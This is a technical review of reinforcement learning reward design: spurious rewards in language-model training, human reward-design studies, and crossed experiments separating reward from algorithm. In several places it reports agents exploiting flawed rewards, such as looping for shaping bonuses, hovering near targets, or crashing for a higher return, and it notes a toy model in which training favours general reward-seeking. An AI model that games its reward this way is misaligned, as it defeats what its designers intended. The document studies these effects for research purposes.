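Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning can overstate the effect of the reward, because the model may already have had some of the abilities it shows afterward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points.

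Under a random reward, every policy has the same expected return, so all are optimal, including the model's initial policy. The reward therefore can't explain why accuracy improved. Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's existing behavior. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It answered 61% of problems correctly when it wrote code and at most 35% when it didn't. During training with the random reward, the share of answers with code eventually rose to about 96%.

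Other experiments rewarded the model for giving its own most common answer to each question, for giving a common wrong answer, or for putting any answer in a box. The table shows the results after 150 training steps.

| Reward for | Accuracy | Answers with code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 49.4% | 65% |
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 47% |
| The most common answer | 76.4% | 72% |
| Common wrong answers | 73.6% | 86% |
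| Any boxed answer | 71.4% | 93% |

The first two trained models differ by less than two points in accuracy, but one writes code in about half of its answers and the other in nearly three quarters. This is some of the clearest evidence from language models that different rewards can produce similar scores but different behaviour, though the models may not have converged after 150 steps.

The results depended heavily on the starting model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes hurt them. Shao and colleagues made models begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python", without any training. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu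 argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. By that standard, much of the gain from random rewards disappears.

The algorithm seems to matter too. GRPO, like PPO, uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012, but one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore tends to favour what the model already does often. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably raised accuracy over 650 steps, and some runs improved while others got worse.

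Other researchers doubt that clipping is the main cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews evidence that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On AIME 2025, an exam newer than the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that these other rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. But Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argues that gains can also occur when a model has not seen the test problems. Chen found that clipping makes a model's output less varied under random rewards, but that this alone is not enough to improve accuracy.

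*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting model more directly by training two versions of a model on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version changed more than the other, and neither the reward nor the data could have caused that difference. A study of process rewards that uses only Qwen models may therefore find an effect that depends on Qwen's existing behavior.

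### Which successful strategy wins

If several strategies earn high rewards, their frequency before training helps determine which one the model ends up with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator equation, borrowed from population genetics, to predict how common a behaviour will become. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)), change at a rate proportional to its reward advantage over the alternatives. A behaviour that starts in 1% of answers then takes about 3.3 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 20%, given the same advantage. The report fits the learning rate to a single run and compares the predictions with the results of 318 runs. The equation also predicted whether different rewards would make a misbehaviour more or less common, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning.

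According to this equation, two strategies that earn the same reward stay in the same proportion to each other, but in the earlier policy-gradient example with two equally good routes, the more common route became even more common. In both cases, a strategy rare at the start stays rare unless it earns more reward. A process reward that slightly favours one of two successful strategies could therefore eventually change which one dominates, even if both give the right answer equally often.

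Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. Task variety may be one such pressure. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training can favour a general strategy, such as seeking reward, over habits that help with only one task. For example, if 1,000 updates are spread over ten kinds of task, about 100 can strengthen a habit that helps with only one kind, while all 1,000 can strengthen a strategy that helps with every kind. Adding new tasks could therefore change the final policy even if the reward for each existing task stayed the same.

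## Studies of how people design rewards

Designers usually write a shaped reward by training agents on successive drafts, so the algorithm they train with helps determine which draft they keep.

### How a reward gets tied to an algorithm

Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, describes the usual process in four steps. The designer drafts a reward, picks an algorithm, trains a policy and, if the policy isn't right, revises the reward and trains again. In effect, the designer looks for the reward R with the highest value of

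F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that algorithm A learns from R, and F is that policy's score on the task metric. With a different algorithm in place of A, a different reward may come out on top.

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners at companies and universities who had all designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error, and 15 had shaped it. When performance levelled off too low, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its hyperparameters. Fifteen had drawn on a reward that someone else had written, which may have suited an algorithm they never used.

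Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. Eight of the research teams explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Booth and colleagues report that all of the surveyed publications used trial and error, but the review had no such information about the other 11. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) states that experts still commonly work this way, but it cites the same two studies, so it adds no independent evidence.

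Knox and colleagues point out that comparing algorithms on such a reward tends to favour the algorithm the designer used while tuning the reward. They also suspect that designers train agents for longer after settling on a reward. If so, designers choose rewards based on how agents perform in short training runs, and a reward that leads to quick early progress may not lead to the best converged policy.

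They see nothing wrong with tuning a shaping term by trial and error if the designer keeps it separate from the true reward, because the term is then part of the method for solving the task rather than part of the task's definition. But none of the eight papers that used reward shaping and that they studied closely described such a separation.

Trial and error can also leave faults in a reward. Knox and colleagues compared staying parked with driving halfway to the destination and crashing. Seven of the nine rewards they could check gave the crash a higher return. For example, a car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing ends with 3, while a parked car ends with 0. Arriving safely may still be optimal under such a reward, but an agent that hasn't learned to do so gets a higher return by driving until it crashes than by staying parked.

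Language models can now run the same loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of a method called Eureka, in which a language model wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task. PPO trained on each reward for a million steps, reaching success rates from 0% to 89%, and Eureka kept the best reward for revision. This selection could easily discard a reward that would have worked with SAC, or with PPO after more training.

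### Thirty designers and one gridworld

Booth and colleagues studied how people design rewards by giving 30 participants an hour each with Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld from their crossed experiments. Participants chose four reward numbers, an algorithm, and its hyperparameters. They trained agents and submitted their best combination. They could see graphs of the task metric and of the return under their own reward.

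Twenty-eight participants tried at least two rewards, and the average was 4.1. Almost all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one.

Shaping was still reasonable to try. On the researchers' machine, 5,000 episodes took about three minutes with DDQN and eight and a half with A2C, so participants had little time to wait for a slow learner. The designers of the ten best agents, ranked by performance accumulated over training, also received a $10 bonus, which encouraged participants to look for fast learning as well as a good final policy.

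### Testing the rewards without a learner

Booth and colleagues used value iteration to check whether the submitted rewards described the right task. This method computes a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the environment. It repeatedly updates each state's value to the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, until the values barely change. This takes little computation because, for a given layout, the 4 × 4 grid has only 64 combinations of location, hunger and thirst.

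For each layout, the researchers computed one policy from the sparse reward with γ = 0.99 and another from the participant's reward and chosen discount factor. They then ran both policies for 100 episodes and counted the steps without hunger. If the averages were equal, they considered the participant's reward valid for that layout.

| Grid | Valid with food and water in adjacent corners | Valid with food and water in opposite corners |
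|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

In the hardest layout, 16 of the 30 rewards (53%) failed, meaning that even a perfect learner trained on them would have eaten less often than one trained on the sparse reward. Even a small loss counts as a failure in this test, and some failures may come from the chosen discount factor. The failure rate also depends on the grid. The researchers switched to the smaller grid after seeing the first 12 participants struggle.

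One participant, P23, submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], where the numbers are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns up to 0.5 per step. Suppose it instead walks to the food, eats for about ten steps until it gets thirsty, and walks back:

- With the food three steps away, it earns 3 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 11.35 in 16 steps, or about 0.71 per step.
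- With the food nine steps away, it earns 9 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 0.05 = 14.05 in 28 steps, or about 0.50 per step.

These figures assume that the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food. On a three-step trip it gets thirsty 27% of the time, and the trip is still worthwhile on average. On a nine-step trip it gets thirsty 61% of the time and has to turn back without eating, which brings the average well below 0.5. The optimal policy in the hard layout is therefore to stay at the water and go hungry.

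Participants could easily miss this kind of fault. Each training run placed the food and water at random, and only a third of the possible placements put them in opposite corners, so someone who trained a single agent on a reward had a two-in-three chance of never seeing such a layout. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this problem with a method that proposes new environments to designers as they revise a reward, and reports a trial with 14 robotics experts.

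### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by rating how good each state was. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. P25 therefore assigned −1 to being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and 1 to being neither. This is a defensible ranking of single moments, but an agent adds up its rewards over time, and the optimal policy under this reward is to drink forever.

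Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, warned that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food, but the reward P23 submitted has this flaw.

Booth and colleagues plausibly conclude from the transcripts that neglecting accumulation was the main cause of invalid rewards. But rating states doesn't always lead to an invalid reward. About 25 participants rated states and only 16 rewards were invalid, so at least about nine of those participants must have submitted a valid reward.

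A rating of how good each state is would make a reasonable potential, but P25 mistakenly rewarded the agent for being in a good state instead of only for reaching it. If P25 had kept the sparse reward and used the four ratings as Φ, the agent would have gained 1.3 (ignoring discounting) for quenching its thirst while hungry and lost the same amount when it became thirsty again. Continuing to drink would have earned it almost nothing.

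### Did participants overfit their rewards?

To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward that each participant had tried. They counted a submitted reward as overfit if, with at least one of the algorithms, another of the participant's rewards led to an accumulated score more than 20,000 higher over 5,000 episodes. By this standard, 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted. This count excludes eight others who had tried only one reward or submitted one that failed even in the easy layouts.

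This is weaker evidence of overfitting than it sounds. A threshold of 20,000 amounts to four steps without hunger per episode. With about four rewards per participant and three algorithms, a typical submission went through about nine comparisons, and losing one was enough for the participant to count as overfitting. The scores are also noisy. When the researchers retrained DDQN on one of the crossed experiment's rewards, its average score moved by more than four times the threshold. Some participants would probably have counted as overfitting by chance.

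The test also replaced each participant's own algorithm settings with standard ones, so it doesn't show that the submitted reward was better in the learning context where the participant tuned it. The definition of reward overfitting requires this. Some participants may simply have picked the wrong reward.

Participant P20 tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Multiplying the first reward by 100 and adding 5 gives [−5, 15, −5, 105], which is nearly the same as the second. Such rescaling doesn't change the optimal policy in this task, so DDQN probably failed mostly because of the reward's scale. A lower learning rate might have prevented the failure.

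A stricter measure in the paper's appendix averages each reward's scores over all three algorithms and counts the reward as overfit only if another beats that average by 20,000. By this measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfit. I think this is the better estimate, although it has the same problems with noise and standard settings.

The participants also differed from typical professional designers. All but one were students, including seven undergraduates, and they had an hour to work on one small gridworld. A robotics team has months and knows its task better, but it also has far more reward terms to get wrong. The survey is better evidence that trial and error is common, while the observation study shows more about the mistakes that can remain afterward.

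### Checking a reward before training

Designers could avoid tying a reward to an algorithm by judging it without training an agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It compares a person's preference ranking of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did from start to finish, with a ranking of the same trajectories by their discounted return under the reward. The coefficient is Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings, adjusted for ties.

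Suppose a reward gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

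Potential-based shaping doesn't alter the coefficient if all the trajectories start in the same state and meet the usual conditions on how they end. Shaping then subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from every return, so the order of the returns stays the same. If the starting states differ, the order can change. For example, if one trajectory returns 10 from a state with potential 5 and another returns 8 from a state with potential 0, shaping changes the returns to 5 and 8.

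A sparse reward and its version with potential-based shaping therefore get the same coefficient, even if PPO learns well from one and badly from the other. The coefficient measures whether a reward describes the task, and it can't predict which policy a particular algorithm will converge to.

Other researchers have started using it to evaluate rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that a language model given a very detailed description of the desired reward often wrote a reward no better aligned than one it wrote without any description.

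The 2025 paper tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners compared pairs of finished rewards for Hungry Thirsty, aiming to match an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Seeing only the rewards, they picked the one that led to better-performing agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient and 95% with an added plot of the two rankings. The 41% rise in successful selection that the paper reports is a relative increase, equivalent to about 28 to 30 percentage points.

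The task suited the coefficient unusually well. The "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that the researchers used to decide which reward function was better. The pairs were also very similar. In 11 of the 12, the worse reward function rewarded the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one did not. Choosing the function with the lower number for that state would have given the right answer all 12 times. So the study shows that the coefficient helps people catch one common mistake, but provides less evidence about subtler ones.

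In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The group that hadn't seen it had only five people, and its standard error was also 20 points, which means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward in that group had worked, the gap would have been roughly halved.

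The coefficient reduced participants' reported workload by about 30%, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Neither group trained agents while tuning, so the study can't show whether the coefficient leads to rewards that depend less on the algorithm than rewards designed by the usual trial and error.

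## Experimental designs that separate reward from algorithm

Many papers compare several algorithms by training all of them on one reward. This shows which algorithm does best with that reward, but another reward might produce a different ranking. Separating the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm requires a crossed design, in which each algorithm is trained on each reward.

### Several algorithms and one reward

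In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, SAC and TD3 to make a simulated humanoid copy 13 recorded human movements, such as walking and squatting. The reward at each step measured how closely the humanoid matched the recording. Each algorithm had five runs per movement, and all three used the same hyperparameter file. The average training return was about 1,530 for PPO, 1,260 for SAC and 1,080 for TD3.

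Episodes lasted 900 to 925 steps with all three algorithms, so PPO's higher score came from more reward per step (about 1.7, compared with 1.4 for SAC and 1.2 for TD3), not from keeping the robot upright for longer. This is good evidence that someone who uses this reward with these settings should start with PPO, and the researchers made that pairing the library's default. It doesn't show that PPO is better at imitating movement in general, because the settings or the reward may suit PPO better than SAC. The score was also the training reward, which is an imperfect measure of how closely a robot follows a recording.

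The same paper compares PPO with GAIL, a method in which a second network learns to tell the robot's movements from the recorded ones and rewards the robot for movements it classifies as recorded. The paper's version of GAIL also updates the policy with PPO, so the experiment mostly compares two rewards under one algorithm, although the paper presents it as a comparison of algorithms. The median error in joint positions was about 1.8 times as high with GAIL's learned reward as with the fixed reward.

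Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026), in *PPO vs. SAC*, compared two algorithms on a simulated spacecraft with two arms. Each arm has to bring its gripper to a target and turn it to the right angle. The agent is rewarded for closeness and alignment at every step, and success adds 300 and ends the episode. After 4 million steps, SAC succeeded in 78.6% of episodes and PPO in 7.4%, averaged over five seeds each. But PPO had the higher return, 1,424 compared with 347, because its arms hovered a few centimetres from the targets and kept collecting the per-step reward.

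Under the reward formula, hovering near the targets can yield more reward than finishing the task. With both grippers 3 cm from their targets and 24° off the correct heading (PPO's median heading error), the arms receive a reward of about 3.4 per step, ignoring small penalties. Hovering indefinitely is therefore worth about 340 at PPO's discount factor of 0.99 but only about 110 at SAC's 0.97, while finishing at once is worth 300. So the two algorithms may have had different optimal policies even though they had the same reward.

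Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu tested whether the discount explained PPO's failure by retraining it with a discount of 0.97. It succeeded in 4% of episodes, compared with 10% for the same seed at 0.99, so the discount alone doesn't explain the failure. They also tried a potential-based reward, which doesn't reward hovering. SAC's success fell from 84% to 54% and PPO's from 10% to 0%. Their conclusion that the gap between the algorithms is robust to the reward design is too strong for two rewards with one seed each, especially since they had tuned both algorithms by hand. But SAC was clearly better under the main reward, where its worst seed succeeded 69% of the time and PPO's best 14%.

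### Dividing a gap between reward and algorithm

Suppose algorithms X and Y each learn the same task from a sparse and a shaped reward. These invented numbers give the percentage of trials in which the trained agent succeeds:

| | Sparse reward | Shaped reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| Algorithm Y | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Average | 60 | 80 | 70 |

On average, Y beats X by 75 − 65 = 10 points, and the shaped reward beats the sparse one by 80 − 60 = 20 points. But shaping helps X by 50 points and hurts Y by 10. The difference between these two effects is the interaction contrast:

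(90 − 40) − (70 − 80) = 60 points

If shaping changed both algorithms' scores by the same amount, the contrast would be zero.

These effects can also be expressed as shares of the variation. The four scores differ from their average of 70 by −30, 20, 10 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 1,400.

- The algorithm moves each score 5 points up or down, which accounts for 4 × 5² = 100, or 7%.
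- The reward moves each score 10 points, which accounts for 4 × 10² = 400, or 29%.
- The remaining 15 points per score are the interaction, which accounts for 4 × 15² = 900, or 64%.

With an interaction this large, the averages are misleading. Algorithm Y and the shaped reward each have the higher average success rate, but together they succeed only 70% of the time, less than X with shaping or Y without it. Y's success rate is 40 percentage points higher than X's with the sparse reward and 20 points lower with the shaped one, so a paper that used only the sparse reward and a paper that used only the shaped one would reach opposite conclusions about which algorithm is better.

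Now suppose one team reports 90% for X with shaping and another reports 80% for Y without it. The amount of the 10-point gap attributed to the reward depends on which change is made first. Starting from Y without shaping, adding shaping lowers the score by 10 points, and then switching to X raises it by 20. Switching to X first lowers the score by 40 points, and then adding shaping raises it by 50. The reward's contribution is therefore either −10 or +50. Averaging the two orders gives +20 for the reward and −10 for the algorithm, the same as the average effects. This divides the gap consistently but doesn't show that shaping helps X and hurts Y.

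The size of an interaction also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or relative terms. On the space robot, switching to the potential-based reward lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points for SAC and 10 for PPO, so SAC was more sensitive in absolute terms. PPO was more sensitive in relative terms, because it lost all of its successes while SAC lost about a third.

### How much of the variation comes from the reward?

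*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates such shares in a real experiment. A language model wrote five shaped rewards for each of four tasks, and the researchers trained PPO on every reward with the same five random seeds, giving 25 runs per task. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| Task | Reward | Seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 96% [66, 100] | 0% [0, 13] | 4% [0, 26] |
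| KeyCorridor (a similar task in a corridor) | 50% [0, 90] | 0% [0, 51] | 50% [6, 94] |
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 19% [0, 70] | 23% [0, 100] | 57% [0, 86] |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | 7% [0, 63] | 30% [0, 81] | 63% [13, 93] |

On DoorKey, the reward clearly mattered far more than the seed. On the other tasks, the intervals are so wide that the reward could account for almost none of the variation or most of it.

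The experiment used only PPO, so the 96% doesn't show that rewards matter more than algorithms. The figure also depends on which rewards the language model happened to write. Some of its DoorKey rewards worked almost perfectly, while others failed. One gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. Five good rewards would have produced a much smaller share.

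With one run per combination, the remaining variation includes both the interaction between the two factors and ordinary noise. This matters little when the second factor is the seed, since a seed that produces a good run with one reward may produce a bad one with another. But if the second factor were the algorithm, the interaction would be the main thing to measure, and separating it from noise would take several runs of each combination.

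Wang and colleagues had first tried a method that took less compute. They trained agents on one reward with ten seeds and on ten rewards with one seed, then compared each group's variance with the total. For two of the tasks, this put the seed's share of the total variance at 276% and 440%, though a share cannot exceed 100%. Measuring one factor at a single value of the other can be badly misleading, as in the invented example, where the effect of shaping is +50 or −10 depending on the algorithm.

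### Check the task metric and the optimum first

A sound comparison scores every agent on the unshaped task metric. If Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu had ranked their algorithms by return, PPO would have ranked first.

The next step is to check whether the rewards have the same optimal policies. If they don't, part of any gap comes from a change in the task, and better learning won't remove it. In a small task, researchers can check this directly with value iteration. In a larger one, they can measure the distance between the rewards without training a policy.

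*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the first such distance, EPIC. It removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards and then checks how well they correlate. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the adjusted reward as

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are random states and actions. Suppose shaping has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R. The first term in the brackets then subtracts γΦ(s′), the second adds Φ(s), and the leftover averages cancel if S and S′ have the same distribution. If ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

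The distance is zero if two rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, a positive scale factor or a constant added to every step. The constant can still change the optimal policy in a task where episodes can end early, because an extra reward per step can make it optimal never to finish. Two rewards can also share an optimal policy when the distance between them is above zero. In the three-state example, a bonus of 0.1 for each step closer isn't potential-based, but it keeps the optimal policy.

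EPIC also needs rewards for a wide range of transitions, including impossible ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 transitions from one square to another. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them, so a sample of its experience leaves most of the required rewards undefined. Their measure, SRRD, adds further averages to handle these gaps.

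The distances in *STARC* (2023) account for the environment's dynamics and track the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward more closely than EPIC does. However, Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that the best of them require value functions, which can take about as much computation as planning, so in a small task a designer might as well compute the optimal policies.

Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, these distances can't be used to predict whether potential-based shaping will help an agent learn. But if they show that two rewards have the same optimal policies, any difference in the trained agents' performance comes from learning. Researchers can narrow down the cause further by scoring each policy on the other's reward and checking that the network can represent an optimal policy.

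### Tune every combination equally

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends tuning a baseline with at least as much care and computation as the new method, and stating the budget. Many apparent improvements shrink or disappear when researchers do this. In a crossed design, researchers should tune every pairing of reward and algorithm with equal care and computation, because rewards on different scales may need different learning rates.

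In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) compared SAC, six variants of SAC and PPO on fourteen tasks, using about 27,000 training runs with randomly drawn hyperparameters. They measured how much each algorithm's score fell when it used one group of settings for every task instead of the best settings for each. On continuous-control tasks, SAC lost about 18% and PPO 38%. A study that borrows its settings from another task may therefore put PPO at a disadvantage. But the researchers centred their search on settings tuned for SAC, which may have exaggerated PPO's loss, and they warn that moving the centre could change the ranking.

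The same calculation can show how much the best reward depends on the algorithm. In the invented example, the two algorithms reach 90% and 80% when each uses its best reward, an average of 85%. If both had to use the shaped reward, the average would be 80%, or 5 points lower.

A search can also miss good settings because its range is too narrow. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) checks how often the best 10% of trials have a setting within 5% of an edge of its range, and compares this with all trials. The comparison is necessary because, with six settings drawn uniformly from their ranges, 47% of trials would have at least one near an edge by chance.

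The discount factor should stay the same across combinations of reward and algorithm, since changing it can change which policy is optimal. Final results should also come from new seeds, because the best of many noisy trials probably benefited from luck.

Tuning a reward by trial and error fits it to the algorithm the designer used, so the comparison should include an algorithm that wasn't used in the tuning. A better design is to tune a separate reward for each algorithm and then swap the rewards, as Seo and colleagues did with PPO and FastTD3.

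### Train to a plateau and compare behaviour

*JumpStart* sets its training lengths by trying increasingly long runs on a few datasets and choosing the shortest length at which rewards level off. In a crossed design, every combination of reward and algorithm should train for as long as the slowest one needs. Otherwise, a slow learner will look like one that settled on a worse policy.

Training length can matter more than the reward. On Hopper, Wang and colleagues' agents trained with the task's ordinary reward reached a return of 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. When the researchers used some of the 1,600 episodes to improve the reward with a language model, the return was only 525. On the space robot, a PPO run had a 10% success rate at 4 million steps and levelled off at 15 to 22% by 16 million, still far below SAC.

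Agents with the same score may also behave differently. Al-Hafez and colleagues use three measures to compare a robot's movement with a recording, and the same measures could compare two trained policies that start from the same state:

- The Euclidean measure averages the distance between the two movements at each moment, so it penalises a correct movement that comes half a second late.
- Dynamic time warping first stretches or compresses time to line the movements up, so the delay hardly matters.
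- The Fréchet distance also lines them up, but reports the largest deviation instead of the total.

Simple counts can be useful too. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task with the wide view, agents spent 30% of their steps returning to states they had already visited when trained with the straight-line potential, and 9% when trained with the shortest-path potential. Such a difference should be larger than the difference between runs with the same reward before researchers attribute it to the reward.

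### Use enough seeds to measure an interaction

An interaction is harder to measure than an average effect because it combines the noise from four averages. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is about how much the sparse agents' average success varied on the lava task. With ten runs per combination, the 95% margin of error for the interaction is about 37 points. The experiment would probably detect the 60-point interaction in the invented example, but it could easily miss a 20-point one. Detecting a 20-point interaction four times out of five would take about 70 runs per combination, or 280 in total.

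A permutation test checks whether a difference between two groups could be due to chance by counting how many ways of dividing the runs into two groups would produce a difference at least as large. With five runs in each group there are only 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu report this value because every SAC run beat every PPO run. With ten runs per group, as in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiment, there are 184,756 ways.

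Khabibullaev and Dandekar also planned an interaction test in advance, with the agent's field of view in place of the algorithm. They tested whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less, measured by the number of steps from crossing the wall or lava line to reaching the goal. Because they made four comparisons, they used 98.75% intervals instead of 95% ones. All four intervals included zero. For the shortest-path potential on the lava task, the estimate was +2.7 steps, with an interval from −2.5 to 8.2. Choosing the measure and the test in advance is especially important for interactions, because a large design offers many pairs to pick from afterwards.

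### Switch rewards late in training

If the sparse runs level off at a low score and the shaped runs at a high one, either the two rewards favour different policies or the sparse runs are stuck in a local optimum. Changing the reward after the runs have levelled off can help distinguish these cases.

One test is to take the good policy from a shaped run and continue training it on the sparse reward alone. If the score stays high, the policy is stable under the sparse reward, and the original sparse runs had probably failed to find it. If the score falls to the level of the sparse runs, the learner may be optimising something that favours the worse policy, such as SAC's entropy bonus.

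When an agent has learned to loop for a shaping bonus, one test is to remove the bonus and continue training. If the agent then learns the task, the bonus was probably what kept it looping. If it keeps looping, the result is unclear, because an agent that never reaches the goal gets no sparse reward to learn from. Replacing the bonus with a potential-based version is a better test, since the agent still gets guidance but can't gain from looping.

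Each test needs a copy of the agent that continues training on the old reward, because further training alone might have changed the policy. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *RHyVE* to choose between rewards. They copy a learner's policy, critic and optimiser, train each copy briefly on a different reward, and score all the copies on the same metric. The copies share a history, so starting weights and early exploration can't explain differences in their scores. In their experiments, the rankings of rewards were unreliable while the agent was still weak, which is a reason to switch rewards late.

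Wu and colleagues also switched rewards during training on FrankaCabinet, a task for a simulated robot arm, with eight seeds per schedule. Agents trained on the task-like reward from the start reached a peak success score of 0.215 and ended at 0.022. Agents that began with a dense reward and switched after a short warm-up peaked at 0.389 and ended at 0.163. Both groups finished on the same reward, so the final reward alone can't explain the gap. Extra computation can't explain it either, since directly trained agents given more steps still ended at 0.019. This suggests the early reward affected the final result. But the scores had fallen well below their peaks by the end, so the policies may not have settled. The switch also came early in training rather than after a plateau.

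*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) has a design closer to the one needed here. It compares four reward schedules: sparse throughout, dense throughout, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse, so two schedules end on each type of reward. In a gridworld with PPO and DQN, moving from sparse to dense rewards made the local minima in the loss around the trained network shallower. That might make it easier to escape a bad policy, but a plot of the loss doesn't show which policy an agent settles on. To find that out, one would compare the final scores and behaviour of agents trained on the two schedules that end on the same reward.

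Switching rewards can also disrupt learning because the critic still predicts returns under the old reward. Wu and colleagues tried to soften the change by using the old critic as a potential, but those agents ended at only 0.036. With potential-based shaping, adding Φ(s) to the trained critic's output converts its estimates to values under the unshaped reward. With other rewards, the researcher can reset the critic. The researcher should then also reset it in a copy of the agent that keeps the old reward, to measure how much harm the reset alone does.

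### What the full design costs

With two rewards and three algorithms, there are six combinations. Trying 50 hyperparameter settings with three seeds each for every combination takes 900 runs, and 20 final runs per combination add another 120. At an hour per run, that is about six weeks on one machine, not counting any late switches. Copying agents adds more training. For example, copying an agent at five checkpoints and training it from each one for 100,000 steps under each of three rewards adds 1.5 million steps per original run.

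Tuning each combination of reward and algorithm separately is practical in a gridworld or a fast simulator, but not for a large language model or a physical robot. Tuning on shorter runs saves the most computation, but it favours settings that learn quickly, which may not lead to the best final policy. Testing fewer rewards and algorithms is safer. A carefully tuned two-by-two experiment with many seeds gives better evidence about an interaction between reward and algorithm than a large experiment with one run per combination, although its result applies only to those two rewards and two algorithms.

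Equal budgets don't guarantee equal tuning either. An algorithm with more hyperparameters has a larger space to search, so the same 50 trials cover it more thinly. Kleuker and colleagues note that this put some of their SAC variants at a disadvantage. Reporting how the best score rises with the number of trials would show whether an algorithm was still improving when the search stopped.
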